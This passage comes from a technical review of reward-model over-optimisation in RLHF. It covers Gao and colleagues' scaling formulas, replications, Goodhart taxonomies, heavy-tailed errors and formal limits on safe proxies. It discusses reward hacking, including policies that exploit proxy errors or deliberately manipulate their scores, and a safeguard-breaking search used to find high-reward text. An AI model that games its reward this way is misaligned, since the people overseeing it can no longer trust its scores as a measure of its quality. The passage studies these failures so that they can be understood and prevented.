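which becomes infinite as $d$ approaches zero. If gold rewards are normally distributed under the reference policy with standard deviation 1, no policy can gain more than $\sqrt{2}\,d$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the formula exceeds this limit at every distance below 0.19 nats. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula probably fails near the origin.

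They also tried formulas with a finite slope at the origin. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ gives a slope of $\alpha$ there, but it predicted gold reward substantially worse at larger distances. A power law, $d(\alpha - \beta d^{\gamma})$, needs a third constant, and the best fits had small values of $\gamma$. For small $\gamma$, $d^\gamma \approx 1 + \gamma \log d$, which turns the power law back into the logarithmic formula with different constants. They therefore kept the simpler logarithmic formula.

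### Where the gold reward peaks

The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak and its height are

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.

For reinforcement learning, setting the slope to zero gives $\log d^* = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Substituting this back into the formula cancels $\alpha$:

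$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = d^*\bigl(\alpha - (\alpha - \beta)\bigr) = \beta d^*.$$

The table shows both curves for invented constants, so it compares their shapes and not the quality of the two methods.

| KL distance (nats) | $d$ | Best-of-n, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.2$ | Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
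| 4 | 2 | 1.20 | 1.31 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | **1.25** | 1.35 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.24 | **1.36** |
| 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.23 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | −3.53 | 0 |

The best-of-n curve in this example peaks at 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples per prompt. At half the peak's value of $d$, the gold reward is always three-quarters of its maximum, and here that takes only 12 samples. The gold reward returns to its starting level at twice the peak's value of $d$, which is four times the peak's KL distance. In this example that would be 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples, so nobody would observe this part of the curve in practice.

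With reinforcement learning, the gold reward in the example peaks at 7.4 nats and returns to zero at 54.6 nats. The second distance is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the first for any positive $\beta$. A training run can continue well past the peak because its KL distance isn't limited by the number of samples per prompt.

The position of the peak is sensitive to $\beta$, especially in reinforcement learning, where $\beta$ appears inside an exponential. If $\beta$ were 20% smaller in both columns, the best-of-n peak would move from 6.25 to 9.8 nats and rise from 1.25 to 1.56. The reinforcement learning peak would move from 7.4 to 20 nats and rise from 1.36 to 1.79. A small error in estimating $\beta$ can therefore produce a large error in the predicted stopping point. That error loses less gold reward than its size might suggest, because the curve is quite flat around its peak.

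### Predicting results before collecting them

A formula with two adjustable constants can fit many curves, so Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-n formula on new data. They proposed it after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), then ran an experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). The formula, fitted only to the earlier range, predicted the new gold rewards well.

This is better evidence than a close fit to existing data, but the extrapolation was modest. The formula is a function of $d$, and sixty times as many samples increased $d$ by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16. The result provides little evidence about whether the formula holds at distances several times as large.

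The evidence for the reinforcement-learning formula is weaker. The team fitted it to the low-KL part of each run and compared its predictions with the rest, but they had chosen the formula after examining all the curves. They had also rejected $\log(1+d)$ because it extrapolated badly. Since they chose the formula partly because it extrapolated well, its extrapolation isn't a fully independent test.

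### Larger reward models

To measure the effect of reward-model size, Gao and colleagues kept the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and the 90,000 training comparisons fixed. Larger proxies led to higher peaks in gold reward. Both constants in the best-of-n formula changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with proxy size, so each tenfold increase in parameters changed a given constant by about the same amount. The constant $\beta$, which controls the decline, became smaller for both methods as proxy size increased. The team could use these trends to predict the peak gold reward for different proxy sizes.

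For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ worked for every proxy size, so only $\beta$ had to vary. Since $\log 1 = 0$, the formula gives a gold reward of exactly $\alpha$ at 1 nat, so the fitted curves for all proxy sizes meet there and separate afterwards. According to this fit, a larger reward model lets the policy move further before the gold reward starts to fall, but doesn't make early training much more productive.

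The trend for $\beta$ cannot be extended indefinitely. If $\beta$ fell by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in proxy size, it would reach zero at some finite size and over-optimisation would disappear. The experiment cannot test this prediction, because every proxy was smaller than the gold model.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, also found large gains from bigger reward models, in a quite different set-up. Their reward models are language models that read two stories and name the better one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on story pairs ranked by Reddit votes, then used it to label the training data for smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained policies by online DPO, in which the policy writes two new stories for each prompt, the smaller judge picks one, and the update favours that story.

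Raychev and colleagues report quality as an Elo rating, calculated from the gold judge's comparisons. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the peak rating was 1488 for a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1549 for one with 8 billion and 1719 for one with 14 billion. The gap between 1488 and 1719 implies that the gold judge would prefer the better policy's stories about 79% of the time. Enlarging a reward model can therefore be worthwhile even when it is already bigger than the policy.

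Those judges gave a verdict without explanation. The team also trained judges that reason in writing before deciding, but increasing their size helped less consistently. The 8-billion-parameter judge led to a slightly higher peak than the 14-billion-parameter one (1507 versus 1451).

### More comparisons

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons, mostly with a 12-million-parameter proxy. More data raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, but $\alpha$ and $\beta$ varied less cleanly with the amount of data than with reward-model size. Aouad and colleagues have since proposed an explicit law for data, which a later section covers.

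Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and optimising against them brought little gold reward. Above that threshold, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. However, larger models did not need substantially fewer comparisons to reach the threshold. This last result contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, so Gao and colleagues warn that it may be specific to their set-up.

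A reward model trained on less data also receives fewer updates, which might have explained the threshold. To check this, the team trained some reward models for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons:

| Training data | Loss on held-out pairs |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 0.693 |
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

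Four passes over 2,000 comparisons involve as many updates as one pass over 8,000, but they hardly reduced the loss and did not change the gold reward after optimisation. Improving the reward models therefore required new comparisons rather than more training on the old ones.

Other work also links smaller data sets to earlier over-optimisation. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, the decline under PPO began sooner with a proxy trained on 20,000 comparisons from the AlpacaFarm data set than with one trained on UltraFeedback, a larger set. The paper attributes this to the smaller set producing a less accurate proxy. The two sets also differ in content, so size may not be the only cause.

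Gao and colleagues hypothesised that two reward models with the same held-out loss would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and training data. They compared held-out loss with the gold reward at $n = 1{,}000$ and found what they call weak evidence for this hypothesis.

The hypothesis looks less plausible for reward models trained in different ways. At every size that Raychev and colleagues tested, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge on held-out pairs more often than judges that answered directly. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained against the direct judge reached a higher peak gold rating. The team also trained policies against intermediate versions of one reasoning judge, and a version with 79.2% held-out accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

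The gold judge behind these rankings answers directly, so it may favour policies trained by judges that also answer directly. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different, much larger model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from a policy trained by a direct judge in 42 of them, which is too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking.

### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues found that over-optimisation did not begin sooner with a larger policy. They compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, both optimised against the 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but the gold reward of both policies peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

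After the same number of training steps, the larger policy had a lower KL distance than the smaller one. Gao and colleagues suggest an explanation based on Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading of RLHF, which treats the initial policy as the prior. A larger policy may start from a more accurate model of the human demonstrations, without applying more optimisation pressure. Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

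Raychev and colleagues tested four policy sizes. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that answered directly, larger policies reached higher gold ratings. With a reasoning judge of the same size, the largest policy again had the highest peak, but its rating started to fall much earlier than the smaller policies' ratings. The 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter policies peaked near the end of training, at around step 460, the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130.

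This pattern does not directly contradict the earlier result, because Raychev and colleagues located the peaks by training step and Gao and colleagues by KL distance. The 8-billion-parameter policy could have peaked after fewer steps because it moved further with each one. The two studies also used different training algorithms and reward models. Still, it is unsafe to assume that a larger policy can train for as long as a smaller one against the same reward model.

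The distance at which quality collapses may also vary with model size. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) examines a form of reinforcement learning that rewards varied responses but does not penalise moving away from the reference policy. KL distance grew steadily without an immediate collapse in Pythia models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely over-optimised at similar distances. The method was highly sensitive to the learning rate at every size, so this irregular pattern may reflect unstable training more than model size.

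### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n at the same proxy reward

Plotting gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL distance makes the two methods look more alike, but Gao and colleagues still found two differences.

Early on, reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward than best-of-n. Later it had the smaller gap, and it reached a higher peak in gold reward. A developer who wanted a small improvement would therefore have lost less to the proxy's errors with best-of-n, while one who wanted the highest gold reward would have done better with reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues do not explain the reversal.

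That ordering may not hold elsewhere, since best-of-64 did better than reinforcement learning with WebGPT. Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings and caution that other settings might give different trends.

### The proxy curve

The formulas describe the gold reward, but in real training a developer can observe only the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues also looked for a formula for the proxy reward but found none that fit satisfactorily.

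For best-of-n, the proxy reward was slightly concave in $d$, although it looked linear when plotted, and a linear formula fitted it badly. Fitting the gold-reward formulas to the proxy reward instead gave much smaller values of $\beta$, as expected for a curve that keeps rising, and constants that changed smoothly with reward-model size. But for both methods, the fitted curves consistently underestimated the proxy reward at large distances. The proxy reward bent early and then seemed to grow roughly linearly. A few runs with very small reward models or data sets did not follow the pattern at all.

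If proxy rewards were exactly normal, the gain per unit of $d$ under best-of-n would rise slightly with $n$, from $1.28\sigma$ at $n = 2$ to $1.35\sigma$ at $n = 60{,}000$. The curve's concave bend could therefore mean that very high proxy rewards are rarer than a normal distribution implies, or that the standard KL formula overstates the distance at large $n$. The published fits don't distinguish between these explanations.

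Without a reliable formula for the proxy curve, the gap between proxy and gold reward is also hard to predict at large KL distances. A developer who sees the proxy reward rising steadily can't infer from the curve's shape whether the gold reward has already peaked.

### The curve in later experiments

Gao and colleagues took all their measurements in the InstructGPT setting, though they mention visually similar results with WebGPT. They called replication in other settings a priority. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) was an early outside study to adopt the gold-model design, and several groups have since trained policies and again found that proxy reward rises while gold reward falls.

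Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran PPO on a Pythia policy with 410 million parameters. Their proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the gold model had 7 billion. They repeated most experiments with eight random seeds. In the first round of training, performance degraded severely beyond a KL distance of about 200 nats, and the gold reward became negative. The larger proxies consistently did better, and so did proxies trained on all the comparisons accumulated over several rounds.

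The collapse may have been so severe partly because the proxies were weak. In the first round, the proxies learned from preferences on only 1,000 instructions, fewer than the 2,000 or so comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance. Wolf and colleagues chose a small policy partly because Gao and colleagues had found that policy size did not affect the shape of the curve. Their experiment therefore gives evidence for the effects of reward-model size and data but does not test the effect of policy size.

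*GRAM-R²* (2025) reports the same divergence in PPO training on general instructions. With the paper's baseline reward models, gold scores began to fall early in training while proxy scores kept rising. The KL distance at which quality declines varies widely between projects, from about 10 nats in OpenAI's early work to about 200 for the collapse in Wolf and colleagues' first round, so a distance that is safe in one project may not be safe in another.

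These experiments provide broader support for the rise and fall of gold reward than for the exact formulas. Wolf and colleagues compare their curves without fitting either formula. Raychev and colleagues relate gold ratings to model size, but they do not derive a law in KL distance because the surviving KL data had been smoothed. *RePO* (2025) reports an accurate fit to the reinforcement-learning formula, but it replaces $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ with a measure of how strongly the policy separates preferred from rejected responses, and gold reward with win rates judged by GPT-4. The formula may fit well only because it is flexible enough to describe many curves with a single peak.

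An imperfect proxy does not always produce a single peak in true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. This proxy gives the wrong values but ranks every response correctly, so best-of-n never makes the responses worse on average. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

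The best-of-n formula can represent all four shapes, depending on the signs of its constants. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both positive, the gold reward rises and then falls. If $\alpha$ is positive and $\beta$ is zero, it keeps rising. If $\alpha$ is negative and $\beta$ is positive, it falls from the start, and if both are negative, it falls and then recovers. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at the origin whenever $\beta$ is positive, so the gold reward always rises at first and the formula can't describe a reward model that makes the policy worse from the beginning.

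## Why true quality falls while the score rises

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward fell even with error-free labels. Every proxy has errors, but they don't have to make a policy worse. The outcome depends on how large the errors can get and whether they occur mainly in bad responses.

### Selection on noise

Suppose that the proxy reward $U$ of a response is its true quality $V$ plus an error $X$, and that $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The best prediction of $V$ from $U$ is then a straight line through the origin with slope $\text{Cov}(V,U)/\text{Var}(U)$. Because the error is independent of quality, the covariance is just $\text{Var}(V)$, so

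$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(X)}\, u.$$

If quality and error have equal variances, a response with a proxy reward of 4 has an expected quality of 2, because on average each accounts for half the score. Gao and colleagues prove this identity and show that it also holds approximately for small, bounded errors that aren't normal.

The identity explains why a policy is worse than its score suggests, but not why its quality falls as the score rises. When the proxy reward rises from 4 to 6, the shortfall and the expected quality both rise from 2 to 3. Under exponential tilting, quality increases linearly with $d$, the square root of the KL distance. With equal variances, the slope is 71% of what it would be if the policy were optimised for quality directly.

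The proxy becomes less informative about quality among the responses it selects. When quality and error each have a variance of 1, the correlation between proxy reward and quality is 0.71 over all responses but only 0.27 among those scoring above 4. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that this correlation tends to zero as the threshold rises. They call the effect benign when average quality still increases. Their proof allows the normal error to be correlated with quality, provided that quality has the larger variance. Even without that condition, expected quality is a linear function of proxy reward, so it can't rise and then fall.

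*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes selection on noise as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, because Bayes' theorem gives the correction. In the example, this means halving every score, which makes the predictions correct on average but leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-n picks the same response. The correction changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others. If quality has variance 1, a score of 4 with error variance 1 predicts a quality of 2, while a score of 3 with error variance 0.25 predicts 2.4.

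### When more optimisation makes a policy worse

Best-of-n and exact tilting select responses only by score, so they change how often each score occurs but not the expected quality at that score. With these methods, more optimisation can reduce average quality only if there is a range of scores over which higher-scoring responses are worse on average. PPO can also reduce average quality by changing the mix of responses at a given score.

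For tilting, a short calculation locates the peak. Let $\lambda = 1/\beta$ be the strength of optimisation, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. Differentiating the tilted probabilities gives $\frac{d\pi(y)}{d\lambda} = \pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\bigr)$. Multiplying by the quality of each response and summing gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[V] = \text{Cov}_\pi(V, r).$$

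Average quality rises as long as quality and reward are positively correlated under the current policy. A positive correlation under the reference policy guarantees only that the first step improves quality.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three responses. The reward is 60% quality and 40% a spurious feature unrelated to quality.

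| Response | Reference probability | Quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This reward would look good in testing. Under the reference policy, its correlation with quality is 0.88. If we drew pairs of different responses and labelled them without error, the reward would rank 92% of the pairs correctly. Yet it gives its highest score to the worst response. Gans proves that sufficiently strong optimisation leaves the policy worse than it started. Working through the tilting formula at several strengths shows how this happens:

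| Penalty weight $\beta$ | KL distance (nats) | A | B | C | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 77.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 0.60 | 91.7% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 0.619 | **0.862** |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 76.8% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
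| 0.002 | 3.90 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.401 |

At first, optimisation mostly replaces B with A, which improves true quality. Once B has almost disappeared, the policy can gain reward only by replacing A with C. After quality peaks, the average reward rises by 0.02 while the average quality falls by more than half. The policy becomes worse than the reference policy at a distance of about 1.1 nats.

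Average quality also rises and then falls under best-of-n sampling. It peaks at 0.844 with four samples and drops below its starting value at 19, because the chance of drawing C at least once keeps growing.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms in 2018: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Regressional Goodhart is selection on noise.

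Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leaves the range where the proxy and the goal were related. *Embedded Agency* calls this harder to anticipate than selection on noise, because behaviour can change sharply outside that range. For reward models, Wang and colleagues describe it as moving into regions of the output space that the training data barely covered. A set of 100,000 comparisons contains 200,000 responses, so a response with probability one in a million has an 18% chance of appearing at least once. The reward model must extrapolate a score for that response, and if the score is too high, strong tilting can make the response common.

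A proxy can also fail at the extremes because it leaves out part of what matters. Suppose an answer has a fixed length, a share $a$ of its words gives detail, the remaining share $b = 1-a$ gives caveats, and its quality is $\ln a + \ln b$. Optimising a proxy that rewards only detail will push $a$ towards 1.

| Share of detail | Quality |
|---|---|
| 20% | −1.83 |
| 50% | −1.39 |
| 90% | −2.41 |
| 99% | −4.62 |

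Adding detail helps until the shares are equal, after which the loss grows without limit. Gao and colleagues liken failures of this kind to a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which a proxy that omits relevant features can cause unlimited losses whatever the optimisation method. In toy environments, that model also produced curves very similar to the measured ones. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), Wang and Huang prove a related result, that an agent optimising an evaluation signal must under-invest in the aspects of quality the signal leaves out.

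In causal Goodhart, the proxy relies on a feature that accompanies quality without causing it. Gao and colleagues' example is length, which can accompany informativeness. They expect such features to affect their curves much as noise does. This seems most plausible for best-of-n, which picks from answers the policy already produces, where length is still some evidence of informativeness. PPO can teach the policy to pad its answers, so that length no longer indicates informativeness.

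*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises adversarial Goodhart as the case in which adversaries try to game the proxy. For reward models, the adversary would be a policy that deliberately manipulates its score. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models capable of it.

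### What α and β might mean

Gao and colleagues use this taxonomy to interpret the constants in their formulas, $R_{\text{bon}} = d(\alpha - \beta d)$ and $R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty weight.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" links $\alpha$ to selection on noise. The proxy reward rises roughly linearly with $d$, and under the regression identity the gold reward would also rise linearly, but with a smaller slope. The difference between the proxy's slope and $\alpha$ would then measure how much gold reward is lost to noise. The paper attributes $\beta$ mostly to extremal Goodhart, because simple noise can't bend the gold curve downwards. On this reading, the steady fall in $\beta$ as reward models grow means that larger ones are more robust on unfamiliar responses.

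This is an interpretation of fitted curves, because the experiments did not measure each kind of error separately. For best-of-n, the interpretation is at least consistent, since $\alpha$ is the slope of the curve at the origin. The reinforcement-learning curve has no finite slope there, and its $\alpha$ is the gold reward at a distance of 1 nat. If we measured KL in bits, the new $\alpha$ would be a mixture of the old $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A constant that depends on the unit like this can't isolate the effect of noise. The interpretation of $\beta$ is less affected by the change of unit, which only multiplies $\beta$ by a constant.

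### Rare responses with enormous scores

A different explanation is how large the reward model's errors can be. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty may give no protection if very large errors are common enough.

Suppose that a response with a reference probability of one in a million has a proxy reward of 1,000, while the others average zero. Raising its probability to 1% adds about 10 to the average reward. The distance is

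$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.999999} \approx 0.092 - 0.010 = 0.082 \text{ nats}.$$

If the reward were normally distributed, no policy could gain more than 0.41 standard deviations at that distance. Of the policy's responses, 99% are the same as before, so their quality hasn't improved.

Rarer responses with larger errors can produce the same gain at an even smaller distance. If a one-in-a-trillion response has a reward of a million, giving it once in 100,000 responses also adds 10 to the average reward, at a distance of 0.00015 nats.

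Whether the KL divergence can shrink towards zero depends on the tail of the reward distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of a reward above $t$ falls as $t$ grows. Kwa and colleagues construct a policy that gives rewards above $t$ with probability $c/t$, which adds at least about $c$ to the average reward. Its KL divergence from the original policy is roughly $c/t$ times the logarithm of one over the original probability of a reward above $t$.

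| Original probability of a reward above $t$ | Approximate KL cost of adding $c$ | As $t$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| $t^{-2}$ | $2c\,(\ln t)/t$ | Falls to zero |
| $e^{-t}$ | $c$ | Stays the same |
| $e^{-t^2/2}$ | $ct/2$ | Grows |

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail eventually exceeds every exponential curve, meaning $e^{at}\,P(U > t) \to \infty$ for every $a > 0$. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed proxy reward with a finite average, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL distance. The proof applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and a language model can in principle produce any distribution over texts.

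If true quality is light-tailed, a policy that stays very close to the reference policy can hardly be better than it, so it gets an enormous proxy reward with about the same true quality. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the theorem doesn't show that quality collapses, only that optimisation fails to improve it.

The theorem also doesn't imply that training will find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary training with a KL penalty would increase both the reward and the distance, so quality could still improve. They are more concerned about training with a fixed KL budget. If a policy can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it uses exploits and how severe each exploit is, it can use more severe exploits within the budget by making them rarer or by lowering quality. Lowering quality reduces the reward much less once the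 average reward is large.

Kwa and colleagues find the same result for a simpler form of optimisation, which doesn't use KL divergence and keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average quality returns to its original value as the threshold rises. For example, if quality is standard normal and the error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-2}$, an error above 10 occurs once in 100 responses, while a quality above 10 occurs less than once in $10^{23}$. Almost every response with a score that high therefore has ordinary quality and a very large error.

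### The reassuring case and its assumption

Kwa and colleagues also prove that reducing the KL penalty towards zero raises average quality without limit if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit.

Tilting shows why independence is so powerful. The weight on a response factorises:

$$e^{(V+X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\, e^{X/\beta}.$$

If quality $V$ and error $X$ are independent under the reference policy, they remain independent after tilting, and quality is tilted by $e^{V/\beta}$ alone. The policy's average quality is therefore the same as it would be with a perfect reward model and the same penalty weight. The error's only effect is to move the policy further from the reference. With normal distributions of equal variance, half of the KL divergence comes from selecting on the error. The argument requires tails thin enough for the exponential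 weights to have a finite total, as they do for normal distributions.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked approximately normal for the Pythia model on random text and for Starling on the Llama responses. The distribution of Starling's rewards on random text was ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

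Sampling rarely reaches extreme values, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring text with a method designed to break chatbots' safeguards. The best sequence had a reward of 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the Llama model was extremely unlikely to produce it. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the Llama model, but its average reward would be only about 0.02 higher.

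These tests support light tails within the range they covered. A sample of 16,000 would usually miss a one-in-a-million response, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. The team also measured the tail of the reward, not its error, though a light-tailed reward would usually have a light-tailed error.

If the errors are light-tailed, the positive theorem seems to contradict the measured decline in gold reward. Kwa and colleagues think the decline occurs because error and quality are not independent. A feature that attracts too much reward may also make the response worse, as the spurious feature does in response C. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones did not. Nobody has settled the question by measuring the errors of the reward models in the original experiments.

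### Errors that depend on quality

Even a slight dependence between error and quality can break the guarantee. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is standard normal and the error averages zero at every level of quality. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 for responses with quality between −1 and 1, and zero for all others.

Expected quality falls as the proxy reward rises, even though this proxy has no bias and no heavy tail. It is 0.87 at a proxy reward of 2 but only 0.29 at 4. A score of 2 often comes from a response that really has a quality of 2, but a score of 4 almost always comes from a mediocre response with a large error, because a true quality of 4 is much rarer.

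Average quality should tend to 1 as the threshold rises, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the best of the mediocre responses need the smallest errors to pass it. However, expected quality has recovered to only 0.56 at a proxy reward of 10, and never returns to its earlier rate of improvement. The example still shows that quality can fall as the proxy reward rises even when the errors are unbiased.

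Dependence between error and quality can also make optimisation harmful instead of just useless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call useless optimisation the weak form of Goodhart's law and harmful optimisation the strong form, and prove that the tail of the error determines which one occurs. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest for low-quality responses. Quality in their example is never negative and averages 1. In one version, keeping only responses with a proxy reward above 30 reduces average quality to about 0.001.

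When a reward model's errors are independent of true quality, a heavier tail does more damage. In this example, a lighter tail makes quality fall faster, because it also makes a large error a stronger sign of low quality, and this effect outweighs the first. Measuring the tail of a reward model's scores therefore can't establish that the model is safe to optimise.

### Formal limits on safe proxies

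Skalse and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy would be safe against every possible policy. According to *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), they define a proxy as unhackable if increasing its expected value can never decrease the expected true reward.

Even a proxy that ranks every response correctly can give a higher average reward to a worse policy. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 10. A policy that always gives the middle response scores 1 on both. A policy that gives the best response 20% of the time and the worst one 80% of the time averages a proxy reward of 2 but a true reward of 0.4.

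For a single prompt, the test is almost impossible to pass if all policies are allowed. Average reward is a linear function of the policy's probabilities, and two such functions never move in opposite directions only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, or if one of them is constant. Unless one is constant, the proxy must therefore get the relative size of every gap in reward between responses right. A proxy that fails the test is hackable, which means that some change to the policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. Whether training makes such a change depends on the optimisation method. Best-of-n and exact tilting would both improve the policy in the example, because they raise the probability of the best response relative to the others.

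Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) give a geometric account of how optimisation leads to such a change. In a simple version, each policy is a point in a triangle whose corners are responses A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5 and proxy rewards of 0.8, 0 and 1. Starting from equal probabilities, the directions in which the proxy and true rewards rise fastest are 41 degrees apart. Because this angle is below 90 degrees, a policy that moves straight along the proxy's direction also gains true reward, from 0.5 to 0.72. At that point the probability of B reaches zero, and the policy can continue only along the edge of the triangle from A towards C. The proxy reward still rises along this edge, but the true reward falls back to 0.5. As in Gans's example, the decline starts once the easy improvement, here avoiding B, has run out.

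Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a proxy must contain to be safe under unlimited optimisation. They consider an agent that knows its environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy scores outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. True rewards lie between −1 and 1, and $V^\dagger$ is the average reward below which they call the result catastrophic. Let $\epsilon$ be the average true reward from optimising the best objective chosen without any information about human preferences, plus half its standard deviation. Let $p$ be the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. A safe proxy must then contain at least

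$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger \log_2 \frac{V^\dagger}{\epsilon} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-\epsilon}\right]$$

bits of information about the true reward.

With $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bracket is 2.3 bits. If each outcome is attainable in only one environment in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. The factor $1/p$ appears because any one good outcome will usually be unattainable, so the proxy must identify many.

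A choice between two responses provides at most one bit, so 2.3 million bits would require at least 2.3 million comparisons if comparisons were the only source of information. But a reward model starts from a language model that has already learned a great deal about human preferences from text, and that information also counts towards the bound, so it is hard to say whether real reward models have less information than the bound requires.

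The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about similar ones. But reward models are useful because they generalise. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes, with perfect generalisation within each group and none between groups. They argue that the required information could still be enormous, because a whole group might be as hard to attain as a single outcome. Their argument assumes that similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments. If an agent can usually reach at least one member of a group, $p$ is much larger and the bound is much weaker.

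Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can help even when the proxy contains very little information. For any positive number of bits, there is a proxy containing at most that much information which, when optimised with a KL penalty of suitable strength, gives a better policy than the best one chosen without information. The theorem requires only that some of the equally good starting policies sometimes turn out better than others. It guarantees a suitable strength for some proxy, but doesn't show how to find one for an already trained reward model.

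## Evidence from human judges and checkable tasks

Gold-model experiments show that optimising against a proxy can lower the score the gold model gives responses, but not whether people would also find those responses worse. Researchers can test this by asking people to judge responses from policies at several distances from the reference policy. On some tasks, they can instead check the responses against known answers.

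### Summaries that people liked less

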